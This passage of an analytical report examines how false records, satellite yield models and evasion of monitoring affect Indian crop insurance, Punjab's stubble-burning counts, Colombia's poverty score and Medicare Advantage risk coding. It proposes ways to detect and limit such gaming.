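second village: (762.3 − 750) / 762.3 × 42,000 = ₹677

Suppose the second village's fields had actually produced as much as the first's, and the low records were false. Its farmers would then have lost about a third of their normal crop and received ₹677, less than the ₹840 they may have paid for the insurance. Farmers pay up to 2% of the sum insured for monsoon food crops and oilseeds, and the government pays the rest of the premium. The insurance should start paying when the harvest is 10% below the correct benchmark, but with the false records it starts only when the harvest is 31% below.

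Averaging the best five of seven years drops the two worst records, which protects the threshold against occasional false lows but not repeated ones. In the next table, a village's fields yield 1,000 kg every year, but officials record 600 kg in some years. The last column shows the payment when this year's record is also 600 kg.

| False records in the past seven years | Threshold (kg) | Payment on a recorded 600 kg (₹ per hectare) |
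|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 900 | 14,000 |
| 3 | 828 | 11,565 |
| 4 | 756 | 8,667 |
| 5 | 684 | 5,158 |
| 6 | 612 | 824 |
| 7 | 540 | 0 |

A village that starts under-reporting collects the full ₹14,000 for three years. The payment then shrinks each year and reaches zero in the eighth year. By then the village has collected about ₹68,000 per hectare. When a harvest later really does fall to 600 kg, the farmers have little or no cover.

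Real disasters count towards the two years the rule drops as well. In the first of Mahaur and Khurana's villages, those years are 2021 and 2025, when yields were genuinely poor. If someone had also recorded 750 kg for 2023 instead of the true 1,150, the threshold would have fallen from 999 to 936 kg. The rule gives no protection against falsely high yields, since the best five years always include them.

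A village with seven false records needs five good, honestly measured seasons to fully restore its threshold. If accurate measurement began in 2023, full recovery would come in 2028 at the earliest, and each real crop failure in the meantime would add a year.

### How the old records shaped the new model

State officials told Mahaur and Khurana that they had trained the new models on old crop-cutting data. If those records give 600 kg for healthy fields that actually produced 1,000 kg, the model learns to predict 600 kg for healthy fields. Testing it against the same records would not reveal the error, as in the retraining example with a distorted outcome.

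The same false records also set the threshold, so their effect on payments is less obvious. Suppose every village had always under-reported its yields by 20%. In the first village of the study's example, the threshold would be about 799 kg instead of 999 kg. A model that had learned the same bias would estimate the 750 kg harvest at 600 kg. The two errors would cancel, and the farmers would receive the correct ₹10,468. A perfectly accurate model would estimate 750 kg and pay only ₹2,586, so a more accurate model can leave farmers worse off while the threshold is still too low.

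The errors don't cancel if only some villages under-reported their harvests. Suppose every village normally harvested 1,000 kg, but half recorded only 600 kg. A single model trained on all the records might estimate about 800 kg for a healthy crop anywhere. The honest villages, with a threshold of 900 kg, would then receive ₹4,667 per hectare after a normal harvest. The others, with a threshold of 540 kg, would receive nothing even after losing 30% of their crop.

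Something similar may have happened in Madhya Pradesh. State officials said that rice farmers in Jabalpur district had started receiving claim payments after several years without any, while the soybean districts received less than before. But real losses in Jabalpur, or an end to favouritism elsewhere, would produce the same pattern.

Officials expect the errors to fade over the next few years as they train the models on yields estimated by the technology. But a model trained on its own estimates will tend to repeat its mistakes, because those estimates contain no new information about what farmers harvested. To improve, the models need data from crops that somebody has weighed. The wheat model avoids false training data, but wheat farmers still depend on a threshold calculated from old records.

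### Why payments fell

Mahaur and Khurana interviewed about 50 farmers in 13 villages of Bhopal, Sehore and Vidisha districts, along with officials and insurers. According to Down To Earth (2026), annual claims in those districts fell between 2018 and 2024 from ₹2.18 billion to ₹552 million (75%) for the monsoon season, and from ₹1.1 billion to ₹93 million (92%) for the winter season. Mahaur and Khurana conclude that false reporting was the main reason for the earlier high payments, and that it also explains the low payments now because it lowered the threshold.

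Some under-reporting is likely, because small farmers, district officials and insurers describe much the same practice despite their different interests. Nivedita Mandal of the insurer HDFC Ergo also told a CSE panel in May 2026 that recorded production had been high at the same time as claims for crop losses (Down To Earth, 2026). But the study cannot show how much of the fall comes from less gaming. It included no crop weighing, and its chosen districts were ones where farmers had already demanded an end to satellite assessment.

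The timing also points to other causes. Mahaur and Khurana note that claims in the three districts were already lower from 2021, a year before the state's pilot and two years before the full change. A depressed threshold could explain an early decline, since false records start to reduce payments after the third year. However, officials still controlled the crop-cutting figures and could have kept payments up by recording even lower yields. A depressed threshold reduces payments most when officials can no longer choose the yield that is compared with it.

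Milder seasons are a simpler explanation for the drop in claims. State officials said crop losses since 2022 had been lighter than a few years earlier, though farmers said unseasonal rain damaged their soybean almost every year. Claims fell most in the winter season, whose main crop is wheat. Farmers consider wheat sturdier than soybean, and the accusations of manipulation are mostly about soybean, so weather probably explains a good part of the winter decline.

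Comparing two single years is risky because claims vary widely from year to year. NDTV's *Data Reveals Major Gap In Madhya Pradesh Farmers' Insurance Premium, Claims* reports that farmers across the state received about ₹34 billion for soybean losses between 2021 and 2025, more than ₹14 billion of it in one season. Soybean premiums over the same period were ₹112 billion. That gap needs explaining, but it could come from several years with few losses, a low threshold or a model that overestimates yields.

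The new system can pay out after a bad season. Prokerala's *MP CM transfers Rs 1,460 crore crop insurance to farmers* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the state transferred ₹14.6 billion to 1.05 million farmers for the 2025 monsoon crop. That is about 39% of insured farmers in Madhya Pradesh, based on the count in the government factsheet, compared with 27% nationally. These totals don't show whether the money reached the right villages. Two months later, farmers held tractor rallies across the state. In Bhopal district, farmers brought more than 200 tractors and complained about satellite surveys and unpaid claims from 2024–25, according to Free Press Journal's *Over 200 Tractors Hit Roads As Farmers Rally Against Satellite-Based Crop Surveys* (2026).

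### Empty pods and other errors from above

Soybean growers described fields that looked lush and ready for harvest but had pods with no beans inside. One farmer from Bhopal district asked, "How can a satellite capture what is happening inside the pod?" A government extension officer confirmed several such cases there. The satellite models rely heavily on measures of greenness, so they could easily estimate a normal yield for a field that produced almost nothing. District officials were also unsure whether satellites could judge the dense crops of farmers who sow nearly twice the recommended amount of soybean seed.

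State officials replied that empty pods are more likely to result from seed varieties or poor farm management than from a flaw in the technology. The cause may matter for whether the insurance should cover the loss, but a field without beans has a low yield whatever the cause, so a model estimate of normal yield is wrong.

Errors of this kind could lower payments about as much as the old gaming does. The insurers' own remote-sensing teams told Mahaur and Khurana that estimates could be off by 20% to 30%. In the study's first village, where the harvest is 750 kg and the threshold is 999 kg, the correct payment is ₹10,468. If the model overestimates the harvest by 20%, the payment falls to ₹4,162, and if it overestimates by 30%, the payment falls to ₹1,009, close to the ₹677 that resulted from the false benchmark. A 20% underestimate would raise the payment to ₹16,775.

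Vinaykumar Awate, an agriculture official in Maharashtra, told the CSE panel that yield estimates from crop-cutting and satellites differed widely in some of the state's districts, and called for independent studies. Maharashtra still uses both methods, so it can see where the estimates disagree and send someone to check, though a disagreement alone doesn't show which figure is wrong. Madhya Pradesh can no longer make this comparison for the crops it moved entirely to the models.

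Some complaints about the satellites are really about area-yield insurance. One farmer asked what a satellite would do about a herd of deer that had ruined the crop. Crop-cutting would not have helped much either, because a village average hardly changes when one field fails. District officials mentioned two farmers with neighbouring fields of the same size who had received ₹40,000 and ₹60,000. Growers of the same crop within a single unit should receive the same rate, so the fields might lie in different units, or the farmers might have insured different crops. Without the data behind each payment, neither the farmers nor the local officials can find out why the amounts differed.

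### Who pays for earlier gaming

Everyone in a unit shares its threshold, including people who never influenced a measurement. Past under-reporting mostly benefited those with the most land, but every insured hectare has now lost cover. A farmer with 20 hectares who collected inflated claims for several years may still have gained much more than they have lost. A tenant who began farming in the same village last year has the same weak cover but received none of that money. Small farmers are also likely to have less savings to live on after a failed harvest.

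Taxpayers have paid too, because the government subsidises most of the premium. Insurers that set prices from past claims would have charged more where false claims were common. If the threshold has since fallen, the government may still be paying premiums based on those inflated claims, even though the cover now rarely pays out.

Mahaur and Khurana suggest replacing the threshold for a few years with an "ideal yield", a benchmark for what the land can normally produce. This would restore cover quickly, but farmers and insurers would push the choice of benchmark in opposite directions, as they did with crop-cutting. If the benchmark is 10% too high, the scheme will pay for losses that didn't happen, every year and across the whole unit.

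Another option is to run the current model on archived satellite images from the past seven years and calculate the threshold from those estimates. Both numbers in the formula would then come from the same method. If the model always overestimated a village's yield by 20%, the threshold would also be 20% too high, and the payment would still be correct. This would not correct errors that vary from year to year, such as those caused by a season of empty pods. It would also restore full cover to those who had profited from the false records, which seems acceptable in order to protect their neighbours.

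### Farmers who burn their fields after the satellites have passed

A farmer in Madhya Pradesh can't change the weight that a satellite model gives to a village, and a patwari can't change it as a favour. But evidence from Punjab and Haryana, in north-west India, shows that people can still learn to avoid satellite measurement. Each October and November, many farmers there burn the straw left after the rice harvest. The smoke adds to air pollution in Delhi, and state governments fine farmers they catch. Like the factories in Gujarat, these farmers gain by avoiding a penalty.

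The official monitoring system counts fires mainly with satellites that observe India only between 10:30 am and 1:30 pm, according to The Week's *Satellites missing most farm fires in Punjab Haryana* (2025), which reports an analysis by the research group iFOREST. The group also used a geostationary satellite, which stays above one part of the Earth and takes an image every 15 minutes. Only 3% of large fires in Punjab took place after 3 pm in 2021, compared with more than 90% in 2024 and 2025.

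Other researchers found the same shift with different instruments. Hiren Jethva, an atmospheric scientist at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, used a South Korean geostationary satellite and found that most fires now occur between 4 and 6 pm, instead of between 1 and 2 pm as they used to. NASA's *New Timing for Stubble Burning in India* describes his work and a study by the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO), which found that the daily peak moved from about 1:30 pm in 2020 to 5 pm in 2024.

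The timing alone doesn't prove that farmers meant to avoid the satellites. ThePrint reported that when Jethva first raised the possibility in October 2024, he said it needed checking on the ground. Later accounts are more definite. The Tribune's *Farmers shift stubble-burning time to dodge satellite tracking* attributes to the ISRO study the conclusion that farmers were avoiding the satellites. The Tribune also reported that Vinay Sehgal, a scientist at the laboratory that runs the official count, said farmers had come to know when the satellites pass. A shift of three or four hours within a few years, towards the hours when the official satellites are absent, is hard to explain any other way.

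Satellites also miss fires for technical reasons. Rafiuddin, Ignatious and Rishikesh P (2025), in *Why satellites may be undercounting Punjab's farm fires*, compared the official type of sensor with high-resolution images and found that it had detected only seven of 169 fires. They point to coarse resolution and infrequent passes as causes. Coarse sensors would make the count too low every year, but they can't explain the shift to evening fires, which the geostationary satellites recorded directly.

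The official figures therefore exaggerate the decline in burning. Government fire counts have fallen 79.5% in Punjab and 87.3% in Haryana since 2023, according to Business Standard's *Farm fires fall on paper, but are satellites missing evening-hour burning?* (2026). iFOREST measured the area of burnt land instead. It fell about 36% in Punjab, from 31,447 square kilometres in 2022 to about 20,000 in 2025, and about 24% in Haryana, from 11,633 in 2019 to 8,812 in 2025. The periods differ, so the comparison is rough, but much of the official decline seems to reflect fires being lit later in the day. The rest is real, and the government has spent heavily on machines that let farmers clear straw without burning it.

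Burnt land is harder to hide than a fire because it stays black after the flames are out. A satellite that passes days later can still record it, unless the farmer has ploughed the field by then. Rafiuddin and colleagues put the accuracy of their version of this method at around 75%. Even with these errors, measuring burnt land instead of active fires leaves farmers much less to gain from timing their fires to avoid satellite passes.

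The authorities have been slow to respond. In July 2026 the air-quality regulator asked Punjab and Haryana to buy drones that can spot fires as they happen (Bajwa, 2026, *CAQM asks Punjab, Haryana to procure drones for real-time tracking*). In October the central government told states to monitor burning after 3 pm (Hindustan Times, 2026, *Centre issues instructions for states to monitor stubble burning after 3pm*). By then, most large fires in Punjab had occurred after that hour for at least two years.

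### The ground data that satellite models still need

Farmers can time a fire to avoid a satellite pass, but they can't hide burnt land that way, or soybean, which stands in the field for months. To lower the yield estimate for a whole village, they would have to make a large area of healthy crop look sick, which would usually mean damaging it. In this respect, the satellite model is harder to game than weighing the crop from eight plots.

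The inputs that people collect on the ground are easier to game. In August 2025, Madhya Pradesh had about 131,000 fixed points where field workers record crop height, foliage and soil moisture. The model also uses readings from weather stations, which people have reportedly tampered with in Maharashtra. The scheme collects smartphone photographs of crops too, and these have some of the weaknesses of farmers' own pictures. District officials told Mahaur and Khurana that workers sometimes fill in the field reports simply to meet their targets. A system that accepts such careless reports would probably also accept deliberately false ones.

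Insurers can influence the yield estimates in a way that farmers can't. They send their own workers to collect field data and run their own yield models. When their estimates differ from the state's, the committee that reviews the state's figures may consider the insurers' results. This could correct honest mistakes, but it also lets insurers, who gain from high yield estimates, argue for them in a discussion that farmers can't attend. Nobody in the study accused insurers of misusing this access. Publishing both sets of estimates for each village, before and after the discussion, would let outsiders check whether the changes usually favour the insurer.

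Whether to disclose more about the model itself is a harder choice. Farmers and district officials called the system opaque, and one farmer complained of not knowing when the satellite had passed overhead. But in Punjab, knowing this helped farmers avoid detection. In the Kenyan experiment, people also gamed a rule much more effectively once they could see it. Releasing each village's estimate, threshold and payment calculation would answer most of the complaints without revealing how a particular field report changes the result.

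The field reports don't include harvest weights, so they can't be used to correct a model trained on false yields or to detect a season of empty pods. Someone still has to cut and weigh crops for that, though in far fewer places. A state could choose 500 villages at random each season and have an independent body cut eight plots in each. The photograph trial in Haryana and Punjab reported a price of about $10.71 per cut, so these 4,000 cuts would cost about $43,000. The results would show how often the model overestimates or underestimates yields, and would provide clean data for training it.

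People would have little reason to falsify these measurements if the results did not directly decide the payment in the villages where they were taken. A village that under-reported its harvest by 400 kg would lower the whole sample's average by less than 1 kg, whereas under the old system the same false figure could have brought the village ₹14,000 per hectare.

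## What administrative records show in welfare and health insurance

Without independent measurements, researchers can still look for signs of gaming in the records that decide payments. Economists have done this with a Colombian poverty score that covered millions of people and with the diagnoses that American health insurers report to the government.

### How to detect gaming without a confession

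Suppose a family qualifies for a benefit if it scores 47 or less on a poverty scale. Living conditions vary gradually from one family to the next, so about as many families should score 46 or 47 as 48 or 49. If the records show 1,400 families just below the cutoff and 600 just above it, instead of about 1,000 in each group, then about 400 families that should have scored 48 or 49 were probably recorded with a 46 or 47. Economists call this excess of families just below the cutoff bunching.

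Scores can bunch below a cutoff without gaming. A formula may happen to produce some scores more often than others, and people sometimes actually change their behavior to stay below the cutoff, for example by working fewer hours. A test for bunching also misses crude fraud. If an official records a family's score as 20 instead of 60, the family doesn't add to the bunching just below the cutoff of 47.

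The timing of bunching at a cutoff can rule out some innocent explanations. If it starts only when people learn the formula, the formula's arithmetic can't be the cause. Researchers can also compare the same people's scores under two payment rules, which works even when payments rise gradually, without a cutoff. If patients' files list more diseases after the patients move to an insurer that earns money from each diagnosis, it is hard to tell whether the patients have become sicker or the payment rule has changed what people write down.

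### Colombia's poverty score

In the early 1990s Colombia began to direct more of its social spending to the poor, using a proxy-means test like Indonesia's. Between 1994 and 2003, municipalities interviewed families for the "Census of the Poor". A computer program turned the answers to about 24 questions on housing, utilities, education and family circumstances into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. In towns and cities, families scoring 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the program, but municipal staff did the interviews and typed in the answers.

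Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, analysed the records of about 18 million people in poorer urban neighbourhoods. Sometime after July 1997, the government explained the scoring formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. The earlier records contain no clear jump at the cutoff score of 47. From 1998, many more families scored just below the cutoff than just above it, and the gap grew over the following years.

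Camacho and Conover tested several other explanations for the cluster of scores just below the cutoff of 47. They checked the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found that the formula does not favour those scores. A recession in 1999 could have made more families poor, but it would not have concentrated their scores just below the cutoff. When the researchers applied the formula to household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, which had no bearing on benefits, the scores showed no jump at the cutoff. They also found that municipalities had not just moved their interviews to poorer neighbourhoods.

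The researchers also recalculated each family's score from its recorded answers. Most scores matched, so in most places people must have falsified the answers rather than typed over the final score. To find out how, the researchers looked for families in the same municipality and month whose answers were almost identical. They flagged about 415,000 people, 97% of whom fell below the cutoff, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 survey.

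One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with a score of 31. Their records listed the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor and data-entry worker. A simple search for duplicates found these records, which a bunching test would have missed because 31 is so far below the cutoff of 47.

Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, in a country of about 40 million. That is about a third of the number who should have qualified, and they put the cost at about 7% of the health and social security budget. They describe this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They used the household surveys to estimate what honest scores would have been, so they can't separate officials who altered answers from families who lied.

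### Elections and the poverty score

Many Colombians at first believed anyone who had an interview would get benefits. Municipalities conducted unusually many interviews around mayoral elections, especially in 1997. This timing was opportunistic but not necessarily corrupt. The surges ended after 1998, when officials knew the formula and families increasingly understood that they needed a low score.

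In the six months before an election, the jump at 47 was larger where the previous mayoral race had been closer. A winning margin 18 percentage points narrower was associated with a modest increase in the jump, of 0.17 to 0.18 standard deviations. The closeness of the race made no difference earlier in the same year or in the same months of the year before. This suggests that some officials lowered scores to win votes. Mayors could not serve consecutive terms, but they could help their party or run for another post.

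The jump was also slightly smaller in municipalities with more community organisations or more newspaper readers. This evidence is weaker because these municipalities differ from others in many other ways.

Many of the people who gained from a lowered score, such as a move from 50 to 47, may have been poor. In the 1993 survey, people with a score of 47 had an average income of about $49 a month, adjusted for local prices, compared with $36 for those scoring 25 or less and $682 for those scoring 75 or more. But if officials chose families for their votes, equally poor families without connections were less likely to get help.

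### Whether a secret formula solved the problem

In 2003 Colombia started a second census with new questions and a new, secret formula. Without the formula, an official can't easily choose a set of answers that gives a score just below the cutoff. Colombia also restricted interviews and the award of benefits before elections in some municipalities.

Secrecy did not end gaming. Camacho and Conover cite a 2008 study by Bottia, Cardona and Medina that documents manipulation by individuals under the second census. Families can guess that a washing machine will count against them without knowing the formula, as Indonesian families seem to have guessed about televisions. Camacho and Conover's own data end in 2003, so they can't show whether officials also found a way around the new formula.

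The central government could have caught some of the fraud even with a public formula. A routine search for duplicate answers would have flagged 45,000 people with a score of 31 on the day their records arrived. That search would not have caught an official who changed one or two answers per family, and keeping the formula secret is more useful against that kind of gaming.

### How diagnoses become payments in Medicare Advantage

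Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. More than half of those eligible now get their cover from private insurers through Medicare Advantage. The government was expected to pay these insurers $615 billion in 2026, according to *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare.

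Insurers receive a fixed sum for each member. If the sum were the same for everyone, they would profit by avoiding sick people. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, therefore multiplies a base payment by a risk score. A model calculates the score from the member's age, sex and other characteristics, and from diagnoses recorded during the previous year. The insurer, which is the claimant here, submits those diagnoses.

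KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026) gives the example of a 73-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure. His insurer, which would receive $12,000 a year for an average patient, reviews his medical records and adds a diagnosis of morbid obesity.

| | Without the added diagnosis | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Man aged 70–74 | 0.396 | 0.396 |
| Diabetes with chronic complications | 0.166 | 0.166 |
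| Heart failure | 0.360 | 0.360 |
| Extra for having both diseases | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Morbid obesity | – | 0.186 |
| Total | 1.034 | 1.220 |
| Annual payment | $10,943 | $12,911 |

(KFF prints 0.336 for heart failure, but its totals require 0.360.) The payment is

$12,000 × total / 1.067 × 0.941

Dividing by 1.067 keeps the average score in traditional Medicare at 1, and multiplying by 0.941 applies a 5.9% cut that the law requires because private insurers record more diagnoses. Even after the cut, the added diagnosis brings in $1,968 a year.

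### Why true diagnoses can still lead to overpayment

Insurers can fairly reply that fuller coding is often more accurate. The man in the example does meet the definition of morbid obesity. Traditional Medicare pays doctors mainly for procedures, so they have little reason to list every condition. MedPAC accepts that more thorough record-keeping explains part of the difference, along with fraud and other causes.

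True diagnoses can still cause overpayment, because CMS estimates the model on traditional Medicare patients, whose records are less complete. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 80 cost $10,000 each and 20 have a condition that raises their cost to $12,000, but doctors record the condition in only ten of them. The model then predicts a cost of $12,000 for patients with the diagnosis and $10,222 for those without it, because ten of the 90 undiagnosed patients also have the condition.

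If a private insurer enrols 100 similar people and correctly records all 20 cases, it receives $12,000 for each of the 20 and $10,222 for each of the other 80. The payments total $1,057,778, but the care costs $1,040,000. The government overpays by 1.7% even though every diagnosis is true, because CMS calculated the price from incomplete records. Complete records are still worth having for the patients' sake.

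### Separating heavier coding from sicker patients

Private plans might have higher scores because sicker people join them. In *Upcoding*, Geruso and Layton (2020) accounted for this by measuring the average score of everyone on Medicare in a county, in both private plans and traditional Medicare. If sick people switch to private plans, the average in each group changes, but the county's average stays the same because it still covers the same people. If private insurers record more diagnoses, the county's average rises as more people join them. For example, if joining a private plan raises a person's score by 6%, moving another tenth of the county's Medicare patients into private plans should raise the county's average by about 0.6%.

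Geruso and Layton used changes in counties' private enrolment over time to estimate that members' scores were 6% to 16% higher than they would have been in traditional Medicare. The figure was highest where doctors owned the insurer, according to UT News' *Upcoding Inflates Medicare Costs in Excess of 2 Billion* (2015). The estimate could be wrong if counties' populations became sicker just as private enrolment grew, but the two changes would have had to coincide in many counties.

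MedPAC uses a simpler comparison. It matches the private and traditional groups by age, sex, eligibility for Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) and whether they live in an institution. It then attributes all of the remaining difference in scores to coding, and none to worse health, as MedPAC (2026) acknowledges in a conference poster. By this method, private plans' scores were 17% too high in 2023 and 14% in 2024. These estimates are too high if private members are sicker than the traditional members they are matched with.

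Other evidence suggests that worse health explains little of the gap. MedPAC cites a study by Oseran and colleagues, who used laboratory results and medical records to measure how common several conditions were. Diabetes was more common among members of private plans, but obesity and chronic kidney disease were not. Yet Kronick and colleagues found that private insurers reported obesity 96% more often than traditional Medicare did, and one stage of kidney disease 56% more often.

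In a working paper cited by MedPAC, Meyers and colleagues followed patients whose doctors joined corporate practices, which often share in insurers' payments. Two years later, those patients' risk scores had risen by 25%, but neither their use of care nor a separate measure of their health based on prescriptions had risen.

### The across-the-board cut

CMS has reduced every private plan's risk scores since 2010. The cut was 3.41% at first and has been 5.9%, the legal minimum, since 2018. CMS is allowed to make a larger cut but never has. MedPAC estimates that a 9.3% cut would be needed to fully offset the plans' heavier coding in 2026.

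Cutting every plan's scores by the same percentage penalises insurers that code lightly. A plan that codes at the same level as doctors in traditional Medicare gets scores 5.9% too low, while one that codes 20% more heavily still gets scores about 13% too high. The cut therefore gives lighter coders a reason to code more heavily. In 2024, about 16% of members belonged to organisations that coded too lightly to offset the cut, while eight organisations coded more than 20% above the traditional Medicare level.

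Heavy coding also helps an insurer attract customers by giving it more money for extras such as dental care. In a MedPAC example of plans that cover identical patients at the same cost, a plan with an average risk score of 0.97 gets $15 per member per month for extras, and one that raises its score to 1.03 through heavier coding gets $52. A plan with the top quality rating but without heavy coding gets $49, so heavy coding can bring in more money than a top quality rating.

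MedPAC has suggested grouping plans by how heavily they code diagnoses and cutting payments more for the groups that code more. This would be fairer, but an insurer near a boundary between groups could save a lot by coding slightly less, and one with unusually sick members might lose money it needed.

### Removing diagnoses that insurers can easily inflate

In a 2015 interview with UT News, Geruso recommended giving less weight to the diagnoses that insurers can most easily manipulate, in line with Frankel and Kartik's theory. CMS has since partly done this. Between 2024 and 2026 it phased in a new model, V28, which drops some conditions that private insurers reported unusually often, such as angina. Under V28, CMS also pays the same amount for diabetes with and without complications, so insurers, which had reported complications far more often than doctors in traditional Medicare, no longer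 gain from choosing the more severe label.

V28 has worked well so far. MedPAC calculates that private plans' scores in 2024 would have been 18% too high under the old model but only 9% too high under the new one. The effect was largest among organisations that had coded more than 25% above the traditional level, where the excess fell by 23 percentage points. The change was less than two points among those that had coded slightly below that level.

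The change was still uneven. Three organisations that each had an excess of about 15% under the old model had excesses of 0.5%, 8.6% and 11.8% under V28. According to HMP Global Learning Network's *Medicare Advantage Overpayments Persist Despite New Efforts Curb Costs*, several MedPAC commissioners called V28 a blunt tool that also penalises smaller and more compliant insurers. Dropping a condition from the model also means that insurers get nothing extra for treating people who really have it, which gives them some reason to avoid those people.

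Insurers may also learn to inflate the diagnoses that remain in V28. An earlier revision, phased in between 2014 and 2016, reduced the excess by about 2.5 percentage points. But the excess left after the across-the-board cut grew from 2% in 2016 to 10% in 2023. MedPAC's projections for 2025 and 2026 assume that coding will grow at its recent pace, and the commission warns that the projections don't explicitly allow for insurers adapting to V28.

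### How much heavier coding costs now

MedPAC projects that private plans' risk scores in 2026 will be about 10% too high before the 5.9% cut and 4% too high after it, costing $22 billion. Press reports often quote $76 billion, which is MedPAC's estimate of how much more the government pays private insurers than it would spend on the same people in traditional Medicare. Most of that, $57 billion, comes from selection, meaning that people who choose private plans tend to cost less than their risk scores predict, even before insurers add any diagnoses. Perfectly honest coding would not reduce this part of the overpayment.

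Insurers dispute the coding estimate. *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025), from the industry's trade association, AHIP, argues that CMS would not have kept the cut at 5.9% if coding were as heavy as MedPAC says. This is weak evidence because an agency can have many reasons for leaving a cut at the legal minimum. Buck (2026) makes a better argument in *MedPAC*, a memo for the Better Medicare Alliance, which campaigns for Medicare Advantage. The memo cites an analysis by CMS leaders that puts the remaining excess at only 1.5% to 2%.

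According to KFF, the two estimates are fairly consistent. The CMS figure is what the excess would have been in 2022 if V28 had already applied. Coding intensity tends to increase each year, so an excess of 1.5% to 2% in 2022 could have grown to about 4% by 2026.

Insurers spend part of the $76 billion on extra benefits that members value, so it is not all profit. But everyone on Medicare helps pay the $76 billion, including people in traditional Medicare, who don't get those benefits. MedPAC estimates that it adds about $175 a year to each person's premiums.

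### Limits on diagnoses from chart reviews

Insurers find many of the extra diagnoses by rereading patients' medical records, a practice called chart review. Some use AI to pick the charts most likely to bring in money. Insurers also offer members health assessments, often at home, which can identify conditions that nobody later treats. The table gives MedPAC's figures for diagnoses with no other source in the same year's records of hospital and doctor visits.

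| Only source of the diagnosis | Members affected, 2022 | Diagnoses, 2022 | Resulting payments, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart review | 5.8 million | 9.0 million | $24 billion |
| Health assessment | 3.5 million | 5.7 million | $15 billion |

Together they accounted for about $34 billion, presumably because some diagnoses count in both rows, and for about half of all the excess coding.

Chart reviews can raise payments even if every added diagnosis is correct. Suppose five patients in 100 have a diagnosis missing from their records and another five have a wrong diagnosis recorded. An insurer that corrects both kinds of error leaves the total number of diagnoses unchanged, while one that looks only for missing diagnoses adds five. Several lawsuits accuse insurers of doing the latter.

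From 2027, CMS will no longer count diagnoses from chart reviews that the insurer can't link to a record of a medical visit, except for people who have switched insurers. It expects this to reduce payments by about 1.5%. According to KFF, only a third of chart-review diagnoses in 2022 came from unlinked reviews, so the rule doesn't apply to most of them. Insurers could also put more effort into linking their reviews to visits. Fiedler (2026) points out that unlinked reviews raised average scores by about 1.8% in 2021. Unless that effect has since grown much larger, CMS is assuming that insurers will recover only a small part of what they lose.

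AHIP (2026) supported limits on unlinked reviews but argued that the full set of changes proposed for 2027 would leave too little money for patients' care. In April, CMS (2026) dropped one of those changes, an updated risk model. The across-the-board cut stays at 5.9%, according to Becker's *CMS hikes Medicare Advantage rate 2.48% for 2027*. In January, CMS (2026) had predicted that the underlying trend in coding would raise private plans' scores by 2.45% in 2027, more than the new rule is expected to take away.

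MedPAC would go further and ignore diagnoses that appear only in health assessments, and it says that excluding all chart reviews would fit its approach. It also recommends using two years of records instead of one. Doctors in traditional Medicare often fail to record a chronic disease every year, so this would make their records more complete and narrow the gap with Medicare Advantage.

### Audits and repayment

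Medicare requires the patient's medical record to support each diagnosis. CMS checks a sample of records after it pays, and insurers must return money for unsupported diagnoses. For years this was a very weak deterrent, because CMS audited roughly 5% of contracts a year, checked 201 members in each, and recovered money only for those members. In a contract with 50,000 members, an insurer could expect to return about two cents of every $100 it received for unsupported diagnoses.

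In audits of payments for 2007, most contracts had overpayment rates well above 10%, but CMS recovered only $13.7 million from 37 contracts. Later records obtained by Kaiser Health News covered 90 audits, 23 of which found overpayments of at least $1,000 per patient.

In 2023 CMS issued a rule that would let it apply the error rate in a sample to a larger group of members, starting with payments for 2018. For example, if a sample of 201 represented 5,000 members and overpayments averaged $1,000 per member, the insurer would owe $5 million instead of $201,000. In May 2025 the agency announced it would audit every contract and check more members in each.

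The insurer Humana challenged the 2023 rule in court, and part of the dispute concerned errors in traditional Medicare's records. Suppose a disease adds $2,000 to a patient's costs, but a tenth of the traditional Medicare patients recorded as having it don't have it and cost nothing extra. The model then values the diagnosis at only $1,800. An insurer that reports only genuine cases would receive $1,800 for each patient who costs $2,000 extra. CMS had announced in 2012 that it would allow for this when it calculated repayments, but the 2023 rule dropped the allowance.

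In September 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the rule on procedural grounds. The court objected that CMS had changed its reasons between the proposed and final versions and had not properly discussed the costs to insurers that had relied on its earlier position. By March 2026 CMS had filed a notice of appeal but had not proposed a replacement, and it remained unclear how much money the audits could recover.

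The government can also sue insurers for fraud. HMP Global Learning Network reports that federal prosecutors are investigating major insurers' billing practices, and that recent settlements include a $556 million one involving Kaiser Permanente. That amount is only about 2.5% of what MedPAC expects heavier coding to cost in 2026.

Audits and lawsuits cannremove all of the excess. Audits target false records, and a well-supported diagnosis will pass an audit even if a traditional doctor would never have recorded it. Changes to the model and the across-the-board cut have to address the excess from these true diagnoses.

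### What carries over to index insurance

Bunching tests would suit some crop policies better than others. The Indian policy that paid different lump sums for dry spells of 17, 25 and 30 days gave farmers a reason to extend recorded dry spells to exactly those lengths. If people tampered with the gauges, dry spells of 17 days should be unusually common and spells of 16 days unusually rare. But area-yield insurance in India pays nothing at the threshold and gradually more as yields fall below it, so someone who falsifies a yield has no reason to stop just below the threshold. There might still be a visible dip in the number of villages just above it, but the dip would be harder to tell from ordinary variation.

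Comparing the same places under different payment rules is more promising. If a district insures soybean but not maize, manipulation should lower only the reported soybean yields. Researchers could compare the official figures for both crops with satellite estimates and check whether the soybean gap appeared when the insurance began. They would need data from many villages, because the two crops respond differently to weather and satellite estimates may have larger errors for one than for the other.

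Audits after payment, as used in health insurance, would work poorly in crop insurance. Medical records still exist years later, and in 2025 CMS was preparing to check diagnoses behind payments for 2018, but a field's yield can't be measured again after harvest. Large health insurers can also repay millions of dollars, while most small farmers could not repay one season's claim.

Blocking a rain gauge means going to it and tampering with equipment, which is plainly wrong and may leave evidence. A health insurer changes its inputs through ordinary office work, and many of the changes are accurate. So it is harder to tell gaming from good record-keeping, and small distortions can build up across millions of records without any one of them looking unusual.

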